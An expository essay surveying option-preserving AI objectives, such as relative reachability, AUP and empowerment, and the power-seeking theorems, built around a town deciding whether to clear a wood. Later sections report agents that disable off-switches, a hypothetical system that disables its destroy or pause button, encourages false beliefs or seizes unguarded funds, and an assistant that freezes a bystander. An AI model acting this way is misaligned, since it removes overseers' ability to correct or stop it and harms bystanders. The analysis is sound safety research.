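Quasi-option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice because one will learn something in the meantime. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares building something now with never building it, so it leaves out the possibility of deciding later with better information.

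Suppose Housing brings the town a benefit of 1 this year. From next year on, it brings a total of 6 if people want to live there or −4 if they don't, with even odds. By next year the town will know which.

- If the town builds now, it can expect $1+\tfrac12(6-4)=2$.
- If it waits and learns, it builds only in the good case and can expect $\tfrac12\times 6=3$.
- If it waits but learns nothing, it builds next year anyway and can expect $\tfrac12(6-4)=1$.

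Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. If $u$ is the uncertain benefit from next year on, this is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u,0)\big]-\max\big(\mathbb{E}[u],0\big)=3-1=2$$

Traeger shows that the town should build now only if doing so is worth more than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to build next year without having learned anything. These are 2 and 1, and building now is worth only 2, so the town should wait. Comparing building now with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly suggest a tie. The investment economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck define option value differently, as what the chance to decide later adds to the best choice available now. By their definition it is 1, so two standard measures of the option differ by a factor of two even when the odds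 and payoffs are agreed.

Whether the town should wait depends on how likely it thinks the good outcome is and how much it will learn by waiting. If the good outcome has an 80% chance, building now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 4.8, so the town should build. The two options are worth the same when the chance is 75%. If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely and the town has only a survey to go on, the survey has to be right more than 80% of the time to justify the delay. If the town will learn nothing, waiting just loses this year's benefit.

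People's values matter just as much. A resident who values the bad outcome at −2 rather than −4 gets a quasi-option value of 1 and has no preference between building and waiting. A family that needs a home might value the first year at 4 instead of 1. For this family the quasi-option value is still 2, but building now is worth 5 and waiting 3.

The relative reachability penalty for building is 0.66 in all these cases because the formula doesn't include the odds, the stakes, or the prospect of learning. The theorem about an assistant that is told its goal later does include a chance of learning, so it is closer to the economists' account. But an option-preserving objective that leaves these factors out doesn't distinguish between useful and pointless delays.

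The economists' argument supports keeping the choice open, rather than preserving the Wood as such. The OECD points out that deciding to preserve a forest forever also gives up the chance to decide later, and is worse than waiting whenever the forest might turn out to be worth less than the farmland. Relative reachability correctly penalizes a permanent ban on clearing the Wood, because the ban would cut the town off from Fields and Housing. The penalty is 0.66, the same as for building.

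Few researchers have measured how large these values are in practice. In a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but it mattered much less than how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for cleaner water.

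### When waiting does the damage

In the example so far, the town can still have everything next year that it could have this year. But if half the families who need houses would move away during the year, waiting would be irreversible too, and the good outcome might be worth only 3 by the time the town decided. Waiting would then be worth 1.5, and the town should build now.

The OECD describes the same difficulty with global warming. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better science. But warming continues in the meantime, and some of its damage is permanent, so there is also a reason to act early. Both reasons rest on irreversibility, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine which is stronger.

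A disease in the Wood would put the town in this position. Treatment costs 2, which the town can't get back, and the disease has an even chance of being harmless. Losing the whole Wood would cost 10. If the town waits a year, it will know whether it needs the treatment, but if the disease is deadly, some of the trees will have died. If a tenth of them die, waiting costs 1.5 on average, including any later treatment, which is less than the cost of treating now. If a third die, it costs about 2.7. A system with an inaction baseline would get no penalty for waiting in either case.

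The town may also have options between building everything and waiting. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some standard conclusions need changing when development comes in degrees. If the town can find out whether people want its houses only by building some, a small trial can be better than both extremes. In that case, passive waiting is worth 1, building everything now is worth 2, and building on a tenth of the land first is worth 2.9. A plain reversibility penalty would discourage the trial as strongly as the full project.

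### Options that nobody uses

A system that pursues these objectives might also keep options open forever and never let anyone use them. The risk is clearest with empowerment, because an option adds to the score even if nobody ever takes it. A copilot that maximized a helicopter pilot's empowerment over the next few seconds would hover instead of landing, because a helicopter on the ground can reach fewer places in that time. If the options belong to the system rather than to people, accumulating them also gives the system more power.

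Once the town learns that people want the houses, waiting has no more quasi-option value, and the town builds. But the penalty for building is still 0.66 that year and every year after, so a system with a high enough scale factor will postpone the houses indefinitely.

Unused options aren't always wasted. A fire extinguisher can be worth having for twenty years even if nobody ever uses it. Another reply is that the copilot doesn't look far enough ahead. A helicopter that keeps hovering runs out of fuel, while landing lets the pilot fly again tomorrow. This reply works when using one option opens up others, as with education or investment, but not for a holiday, which may only leave the person with less money. A system with a very long horizon would have more reason to oppose the holiday, since the money could keep growing.

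Heitzig and Potham argue that their system would eventually obey, because a person whose orders were never carried out couldn't attain any goal and would have little power. This is an advantage over empowerment, but their result about confirmations depends on the system committing in advance. While the choice between A and B is open, the person has about 0.9 bits of power at a factor of 0.99, and once the system has done A, the person has none. Without the commitment, the system would therefore have a reason to ask again each time, as long as it expected to obey later. They derive the result for a system that completely ignores people's later power. A system that gave it weight would have another reason to delay.

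The best answer is to preserve options only while somebody may still learn something. The assistant in the theorem does this, because once it learns its goal, it pursues that goal even if the others become unreachable. This largely solves the problem of hoarding options, provided that someone has the authority to end the waiting. In the town, the council might end it while half the residents still wanted another year to think.

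### People who are not yet born

With a longer horizon, more of the people affected have not been born yet. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a loss a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same loss today. With a factor of 0.9, it counts for about 0.003%, which gives almost no weight to the great-grandchildren of people alive today.

A designer who does not discount at all may still be unfair to some generations. With a discount factor of 1, a reachability measure depends only on whether the Wood eventually recovers, so it leaves out everyone who lives before then. If a new forest needed 400 years to become like the old one, instead of never matching it, the undiscounted penalty for clearing the Wood would be zero, even though about sixteen generations would live without it.

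To count those people, a designer has to add up losses over everyone who will ever live in the town. Heitzig and Potham first combine the power of everyone alive at each time and then combine the results over time, partly to allow comparisons between generations. They also describe the reverse order, in which the system first works out each person's power over a lifetime, perhaps with a discount factor based on life expectancy. They acknowledge that population size is an issue either way. In their main formula, every additional person lowers the total unless that person is all-powerful. If the population doubles and everyone has as much power as before, the total falls by one bit. A patient system that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to keep the next generation small.

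They also suggest a rule for systems that have some other task. An action is permissible only if people's expected long-term power is at least as good as if power stayed at the current generation's level forever. How much this rule protects later generations depends on the system's discount factor. Suppose the population is stable, everyone has 1 bit of power, and the exponents for inequality between people and between times are both 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rule would allow a plan that gave everyone 2 bits for 11 years and then 0 bits forever. The period with 2 bits would have to last about 110 years at a factor of 0.99, and about 1,100 years at 0.999.

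## Whose options are counted

The running example has treated the town as a single planner that holds all the options. The formulas for reversibility and option value measure what the AI system could still do and use it as a stand-in for what people could still do. In Krakovna and colleagues' definition of reachability, the best plan for getting from one state to another is the best plan the system could carry out. The auxiliary goals in AUP are likewise goals for the system to pursue.

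### When the stand-in fails

The system's own options are often a good stand-in for other people's. For example, a crate wedged in a corner is stuck for everyone. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also makes the earlier argument for keeping corrections possible. That argument is another reason to protect the system's own abilities, as long as the system keeps working for the people who correct it.

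The stand-in fails when the system and the people around it can do different things. A robot that parks a heavy box on a staircase can move it away, so its penalty is close to zero, but a resident who can't lift the box is stuck upstairs. Similarly, if the town's planning system moves all decisions about land into software that only it can operate, and then takes no requests, it can still turn the Wood into Fields or Housing next year. The relative reachability penalty is therefore zero, but the residents' goal-attainment power has dropped from 1.57 bits to 0. The penalty can also be too high. If the system cannot plant trees but the residents can, it gets the full penalty for losing a Wood that they could bring back.

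In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object that earlier work on side effects considered only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent's reward also includes a measure of how well others are likely to do, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one test, two agents share a workshop, and each needs the only key to the factory and loses a point for every step.

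| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | Its score | The other's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses one point by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90 points, so even a slight concern for others prevents most of the harm. But the first agent needs to know roughly what the other one wants.

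### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measures the person's options instead. Its assistant receives its ordinary reward plus a multiple of the person's empowerment. In the paper's example, a robot could carry a person down a hallway full of heavy objects or clear a path, and clearing the path leaves the person in control.

The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see where the person wants to go. One version of the assistant maximized the person's empowerment, and another guessed the goal from the person's movements. With the person trapped in the middle of the grid, the guessing assistant always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one was right. It succeeded 55% of the time when the right goal was missing from its list, and 50% when every square was a candidate.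 It failed by putting a block on top of the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the guessing assistant had two candidates that included the right goal.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that could not see the landing site. The participants landed 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included empowerment and 17% when it didn't. They found parts of the task easier with the empowerment copilot. They also reported more control, but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered.

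Empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the copilot instead measured how widely the lander's end positions varied across ten random flights. The person and the copilot both steer the lander, so this measure doesn't separate the person's options from the copilot's.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoided this by measuring the variety of states that another agent, the leader, can reach given the helper's actions. All their leaders were simulated. The helper learned to hold a door open for the leader. In a foraging game, it helped about as much as a helper trained on the leader's reward, and in a game of tag, a team of three such helpers did better than a team trained on that reward.

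In another layout, the leader's target lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have few places to go inside the corridor. A helper with a longer horizon did not block the entrance. For comparison, Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method of Du and colleagues. A helper using that method left the entrance clear with a horizon of one step but blocked it with horizons of three and twelve steps.

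For the larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure that took less computation: how unpredictable the leader's next move was. A leader with several apples nearby scores high, and one that has to wait for help scores low. But people who know what they want also act predictably, so a resident who has made up her mind would score as if she had no choice.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a related quantity called effective empowerment, which is calculated from how the person actually behaves instead of taking the maximum over all the ways they might behave. This change lets an assistant learn from observed behavior in larger settings, such as the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees people some reward on average. The proof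 assumes that every state is within reach and that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The result by Ji and colleagues also relied on an even prior.

An option that nobody uses adds nothing to effective empowerment. If all the residents vote for the Wood every year, their votes carry no information. A system could abolish the vote without lowering their score, even though the residents could no longer change their choice.

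### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Predictable code carries little information, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. Their method, Empower, takes the start of an existing program and finds the longest continuation that another language model would have found unsurprising:

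$$i^*=\max\{\,i:\ -\log\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta\,\}$$

Tokens are word fragments, $\hat\pi$ is the probability the model gives them, and $\eta$ is a threshold. The assistant learns to write those $i^*$ tokens and then stop.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, a relative difference of 31%, and deleted less of the code they had accepted from Empower. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

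Empower made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from its rival, and its suggestions were about half as long. People may therefore have preferred Empower because it interrupted them less, whether or not it gave them more control. Tests with simulated programmers are some evidence against this explanation, because Empower also led to more correct programs than an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens.

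It is less clear whose decisions the assistant leaves open. A general language model estimated which text was predictable, and a different language model had written the training programs. The conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training text as what the assistant "is confident every human would write", but some of that text would involve real decisions for a programmer with unusual habits.

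### The bystander

Each of these assistants helps one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, ask what happens to a bystander, someone the assistant affects but doesn't work for. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms, so that everyone else finds it harder to meet. They define the bystander's loss as

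$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

Here $J_B$ is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments discounted. $\pi_A$ is the assistant's learned behavior, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a reference assistant in the same surroundings. If $D_B$ is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta$. Suppose the assistant takes such actions more often than the reference does, by a discounted total of at least $\eta$, and everything else it does benefits the bystander by at most $\varepsilon$. Then the bystander loses whenever $\eta\delta>\varepsilon$. This is little more than a restatement of the fact that the losses exceed the gains, but it does make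 clear that opportunities for trade-offs harm the bystander only if the assistant takes them.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of five-by-five grid worlds, to measure how often an assistant reduces a bystander's empowerment. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. Walls and boxes block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. It learns either to maximize the user's empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. No part of its reward depends on the bystander. The baseline is an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

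| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any drop, however small. If the experiments applied it literally, an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score around 50%, so most of these figures are weak evidence of systematic harm. In the top two rows, the difference between the objectives was not significant. The layouts also start with boxes around the user and a clear path for the bystander, so the bystander has more to lose than to gain.

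The 96% is much harder to explain away. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would wander at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them. Greater capability therefore made things much worse under the first objective but, on the whole, better under the empowerment objective. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

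The researchers also looked at the layouts where the bystander lost most. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes into a narrow passage and waited inside it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go that way. This third case counts as a loss only because the bystander's outcome is compared with what would happen under a random assistant, which would sometimes free them by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing.

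One remedy is to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Under the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and someone who had paid for the assistant might well object to equal weighting.

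### Adding people up

Even when a system counts everyone's interests, the result depends on how it combines them. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, several agents enter a room by different doors, and each wants to play with the same doll. The first agent has to decide where to leave it. If it maximizes the average benefit to the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it prioritizes the worst-off agent, it moves the doll nearer to whoever has the farthest to walk. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it puts the doll back where it was.

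Heitzig and Potham derive their rule for combining people's power from axioms. Three of them carry most of the moral weight:

- Anonymity: the total depends on how much power people have, and never on which people have it.
- Inequality aversion: moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as they don't change places.
- Limited trade-offs: some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.

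Other axioms require, for instance, that the total rises whenever anyone gains power, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. Together with either inequality aversion or limited trade-offs, they lead to the formula

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ in bits and $\xi$, which must be positive, sets the aversion to inequality.

Suppose two residents have 2 bits each, so each can count on getting any one of four things. A plan would give one resident 6 bits (64 things) and leave the other with 1 bit (two things).

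| Way of adding up | Now: 2 and 2 | Plan: 6 and 1 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of bits | 4 | 7 | plan |
| Formula with $\xi=0.5$ | 0 | 0.27 | plan |
| Formula with $\xi=1$ | 1 | 0.96 | now |

With $\xi=1$, each person contributes one divided by the number of things they can count on, and a larger sum means less power overall. The sum is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=0.50$ now and $\tfrac1{64}+\tfrac12\approx0.52$ under the plan, so the plan reduces overall power. It would fail even if it gave the first resident unlimited power, because the second resident's $\tfrac12$ already equals the present total. The result changes at $\xi\approx0.95$, and the axioms give no reason to choose a value above or below that.

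Heitzig and Potham also work out how well the formula protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and a plan takes one person's bit away. If $k$ is no more than $2^{\xi}-1$, no gain to $k$ other people can make up for the loss. Before the plan, these $k+1$ people contribute $(k+1)\,2^{-\xi}$ to the sum, which is at most 1. Afterward, the person with no power contributes 1 alone and the others still contribute something, so the sum exceeds 1. Setting $\xi = 1$ protects the last bit against gains to one other person, $\xi = 2$ against gains to three, and $\xi = 10$ against gains to 1,023. With $\xi = 0.5$, a large enough gain to one other person can outweigh the loss.

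To protect a resident in this way against 10,000 others, the town would need a value of about 13.3. It would then be very hard to make any change that took even a little power from a weak person. If someone with 1 bit lost a tenth of it, giving unlimited power to about 15,000 people who had 2 bits each would barely make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. That defense is strong if the last bit is the choice between staying in a place and leaving it, but weaker if it is a choice between two colors of door.

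The formula treats these cases the same, and splitting goals can also change how much protection a person gets. If the list of goals included eight versions of everything one resident could do, her power would rise by 3 bits. With $\xi=1$, her term in the sum would shrink to an eighth, so the system would give much less weight to taking things away from her.

Anonymity is a natural rule for a town but an odd one for a personal assistant, which would have to weigh strangers' interests equally with its owner's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow a separate weight for each agent. In one example, an agent's shortest path crosses a garden whose owner hates trespassers. If the garden's owner has no weight, the agent walks through, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. The researchers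 warn that someone could deliberately set the weights to harm people.

### Who is on the list

Equal treatment covers only those the designer lists. Heitzig and Potham list humans, and they expect disputes over who counts as human and over population ethics, including the treatment of future generations discussed earlier.

Children are on that list but fit it badly. Myers and colleagues compare a good assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. But good parents also restrict a child's options, for example by locking the medicine cabinet. Because a toddler has little power, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives great weight to anything that increases it, and would keep the cabinet locked only to protect the toddler's later power. Du and colleagues note that the importance of autonomy may differ between age groups and cultures, which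 a single setting for everyone ignores. In the town, a five-year-old has no vote on the Wood but would be 65 by the time a new one had grown.

Nothing in the mathematics excludes animals. Salge and colleagues wanted empowerment to apply even to bacteria, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include the climate and waterways among the "others" that an agent should consider. But animals with few options can dominate the total. Suppose the town has 1,000 residents with 2 bits each, and 500 birds in the Wood with 0 bits each. With $\xi=1$, the residents contribute 250 to the sum and the birds 500, so the system would mostly serve the birds. If the birds were left out, the total would not reflect any harm that clearing the Wood did to them. A designer could give each bird a smaller weight than a person, but that would abandon anonymity, and somebody would have to choose the weight.

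Researchers have measured the empowerment of language-model agents, as Yang and colleagues mention, so an objective could in principle count AI systems' options too. Measuring those options doesn't show whether AI systems have interests that would justify counting them. Counting them would also create a practical problem, because an operator can start a thousand copies of a program in an afternoon. If each copy counted as much as a person, whoever ran the most copies would have a large influence on what the system pursuing the objective did.

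Groups raise a different problem, because some options belong to no single person. Heitzig and Potham's total depends only on the power of individuals, and to calculate one person's power they average over all the goals that everyone else might have. Suppose the town will hold one binding vote next year on what to do with the land. In a large town, a single vote almost never matters, so from each resident's point of view every land use wins one time in three. Each resident then has

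$$\log_2\left(1+2\times0.33^2\right)\approx0.28$$

bits of power over the land. If the system replaced the vote with a lottery at the same odds, each resident would still have 0.28 bits, and the formula would record no loss. Yet residents who agreed among themselves could have secured any of the three land uses, which is worth 1.57 bits to them as a group.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring every group's power over its collective goals and adding it to the total. Thirty people can form more than a billion groups, so a designer would have to choose which ones to count. The town might count its farmers' cooperative, its football club and the families waiting for houses. It would then have to decide whether someone who belongs to all three counts only once, as an individual, or four times, as an individual and as a member of each group.

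## Whether preserving options rewards the accumulation of power

Residents who vote together can secure any of the three land uses, which gives them power in the ordinary sense. An AI system that could secure any of them would have the same power, so an objective that rewards options might also reward a system for taking control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) follows the usual definition of power in debates about that danger, which is anything, such as money or widely useful technology, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Option-preserving objectives are meant to measure something very close to this.

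### Power as a number

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across a range of goals:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution over goals, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the maximum total discounted reward an agent could collect under $R$ starting from state $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent cannot change which state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

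If a planner is equally likely to want Wood, Fields or Housing, its power nearly equals the average attainable value calculated earlier for the town. Leaving the Wood therefore reduces the planner's power by about as much as the relative reachability penalty for the same move.

AUP is also close to a measure of power. If its auxiliary goals come from the same distribution, the average absolute change in their attainability is at least as large as the absolute change in their average attainability. So, apart from differences of scale, AUP heavily penalizes any action that greatly changes the system's power. Heitzig and Potham's measure differs mainly in whose power it counts.

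### Why most goals favor open options

The theorem about power concerns agents that pursue their goals perfectly. Three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to Wood, Fields and Housing in six ways. A very patient planner that starts in the Wood will choose the land use with the highest reward. In four of the six assignments this is Wood or Fields, so the planner doesn't build. Any three different rewards give the same result, because the argument only changes which land use gets which reward.

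Turner and colleagues prove that symmetries of this kind are enough to make most reward functions favor keeping options open. The most important case is an agent that people can switch off. Suppose a running agent can settle permanently into any of nine states, while an agent that is off stays off. Given any ten different rewards for the nine states and the off state, staying on is best for a very patient agent in nine out of ten ways of assigning them. With 999 states to settle into, the share is 99.9%.

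These results assume a finite world and an agent that can see all of it and chooses perfectly. The result about where an agent settles also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, since an agent that cares only about its next step has no reason to keep later options open.

The word "most" can also mislead, because the theorem counts possible reward functions and designers don't pick from those at random. Being off is the best outcome in only one assignment out of ten, yet a designer could write a reward for it in one line. The count also depends on how the modeler describes the world. When the model listed eight housing layouts separately, the government grant made seven outcomes available that the town couldn't otherwise have, and ruled out one, the Wood. Seven in ten assignments would then favor taking the grant, and only one in ten would favor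 keeping the Wood.

Turner later stressed how far the theorem is from real systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli point out that agents can't observe the whole world and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They replace the assumption of optimality with the weaker one that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. If developers could train a system toward any of ten outcomes, and nine of them required it to stay on, most settings would produce a system that stays on, even if it made many mistakes.

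This covers far more kinds of decision-making, but it still counts possible settings. The mathematics can't establish whether the settings developers actually use resemble a typical draw, because that depends on training. The theorems therefore make dangerous power-seeking plausible without showing how likely it is. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

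### When the options belong to the system

A system that maximizes its own empowerment seeks power by definition. This is harmless for an agent in a maze, but a planning system with the same objective would have a reason to seek control of the land, the budget and the council's software. Turner and colleagues mention that other researchers have considered minimizing a system's empowerment instead, because agents with more control tend to cause larger side effects. That isn't safe by itself either, because the town's planner would then build the housing, which leaves it with 0 bits of empowerment.

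A system penalized only for losing options isn't told to gain any, but it is free to do so. Turner and colleagues built their off-switch test to show why this matters. The agent can't reach its goal before the shutdown unless it disables the switch, so the best outcome is that it leaves the task unfinished.

Relative reachability disabled the off-switch, and so did a variant of AUP that counted only losses. An agent that stays on can pursue more goals than one that is off, so neither agent lost anything by avoiding shutdown. When AUP also counted gains, it left the switch alone under both inaction baselines. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also leave the switch alone if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline.

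Penalizing a system for becoming more capable makes sense because correcting it requires two abilities. The system must still be able to do the right thing, and people must still be able to make it do so. A factory robot that hides to avoid shutdown keeps the first ability but takes away the second. The penalty on losses also gives the robot no reason to hurry its own shutdown, since it would then lose its abilities sooner.

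The test had a deadline, however, and the penalty depends on it. Suppose a system could take over the town's bank accounts on any day it chose, and one of its auxiliary goals gives 1 point for every day it controls the money. AUP assumes that after the comparison, the system would pursue this goal as well as it could. By waiting a day, it would then lose only one day's control, just as an agent that waits one step can still disable its off-switch on the next. At the discount factor used in the experiments, the penalty for taking the money now is only about 0.4% of what the goal was already worth. A longer forecast helps only if the opportunity disappears before the forecast ends. AUP therefore discourages a system much more from escaping an imminent shutdown than from taking something that nobody is guarding.

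A penalty on a system's own abilities can miss power that the system places elsewhere, for example in another program or with a person who will act for it.

### What it costs to penalize gains

The town's sold Wood shows the price of counting gains. Compared with the inaction baseline of Housing, saving it makes Wood and Fields reachable again and delays Housing by a year, and if gains count as much as losses, the penalty is

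$$\frac{1+0.99+0.01}{3}\approx 0.67$$

Building on an unsold Wood gets the same penalty. The objective therefore treats rescuing the trees and destroying them as equally large impacts.

Suppose the council gives a task reward of 1 for houses and sets the scale factor at 1.6, just high enough to stop the system from building on an unsold Wood. The council would then have to offer a reward of more than 1.07 to make the system rescue a sold Wood. If only losses counted, a reward of 0.01 would be enough.

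There is a good argument for accepting this. If a rescue is worth that much to the council, the council can say so, and a system that overturns contracts whenever this creates more options would be hard to live with. But the penalty also applies to a system that discovers a cheap treatment for the disease in the Wood. Designers can't use it to discourage dangerous gains without also discouraging useful ones, unless they specify which gains are dangerous and which are useful.

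### When the options belong to people

If the objective measures people's options, it no longer rewards the system's power for its own sake, but gaining power can still be a means of giving people more options. Heitzig and Potham examine this with a system that helps one person and has two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The system can enable or disable either button.

A working pause or destroy button is an option, so each adds 1 bit to the person's power. But pausing the system suspends its help, and destroying it ends that help permanently. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the system would usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button. It would also disable the pause button if it expected the person to press it too often or if the person depended too much on the system.

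In their numerical example, the system adds 10 bits to the person's power and allows pausing if it expects to spend less than about one-eleventh of the time paused. That figure is too generous. Their proof uses the number of bits directly, where their main formula uses two to the power of that number. With the main formula, and with the exponents for inequality between people and between times both set to 1, the system enables the pause button only if

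$$\gamma\,p\,(2^{d}-1)<1$$

where $d$ is the system's help in bits, $p$ is the share of the time it expects to spend paused, and $\gamma$ is its discount factor. At a factor of 0.99, this gives the following limits.

| Help from the system | Goals the person can count on | Longest pauses the system accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 times as many | no limit |
| 3 bits | 8 times as many | 14% of the time |
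| 10 bits | about 1,000 times as many | 0.1% of the time |

The more useful the system becomes, the less pausing it accepts. It is far stricter about the destroy button, which it leaves working only if the person is very unlikely to press it. If the system adds 3 bits and expects to spend 5% of the time paused, the chance of a press must be below about 1 in 2,000 at each step.

This behavior makes sense if the system is as helpful as it calculates. A hospital wouldn't want a visitor to be able to destroy its ventilators. But people may want to shut a system down because they think its calculations are wrong, and the system uses the same calculations to decide whether to let them.

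Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to protect its own existence, and they warn that it might gain more power than it gives. For example, a system that does research and shares all its findings might be the only one able to understand some of them. They say it is debatable whether this is a problem, since people would gain power too. It would at least make people more dependent on the system, and the table shows that a system is less likely to let people pause it when they depend on it more.

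They also list deception as a possible result. In some situations everyone does better if each person expects the others to cooperate, even when that expectation is false, so a system that maximized people's power might encourage the false belief. They suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts, which would add honesty as a separate value.

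### Power to and power over

Philosophers distinguish *power to*, the capacity to do many different things, from *power over*, the ability to make other people do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales uses the distinction to criticize a quick argument that AI systems can gain power only if humans lose it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and gives other people more years to pursue their own goals, so one person's power to do things can increase everyone else's. A basketball coach may have power over the team with its consent, but when power over others is illegitimate, which Bales calls domination, one person's gain is another's loss.

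Power to do things can still turn into power over people, and Bales describes two ways this can happen. An agent can acquire resources that others then lack, through theft or because there aren't enough for everyone. It can also use what it has to control people or to change the world they live in. An AI system might seek control over people because it needs their labor or because they might interfere with its plans. Bales adds that this motive may exist only at intermediate levels of ability, since a weak system couldn't control people and a very strong one might have little to gain from their work or lose from their interference. Even at intermediate levels, trade might serve the system better than force.

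Option-preserving objectives don't distinguish between the two kinds of power. Someone who can order others about can attain more goals, so the measures count other people's obedience the same way they count better tools. An assistant that empowers one user therefore has a reason to increase that user's control over everyone else, as the bystander experiments showed on a small scale. Bales mentions the large-scale version, in which a group uses AI systems to seize power.

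An objective that counts everyone's power can still reward concentrating it. Suppose the system cancels the town's binding vote and lets the mayor decide alone. The mayor's power rises from 0.28 bits to 1.57. Heitzig and Potham's measure treats the mayor's choice as a lottery for everyone else, so every other resident stays at 0.28 bits. Because no one's measured power falls, total power rises however strongly the formula penalizes inequality.

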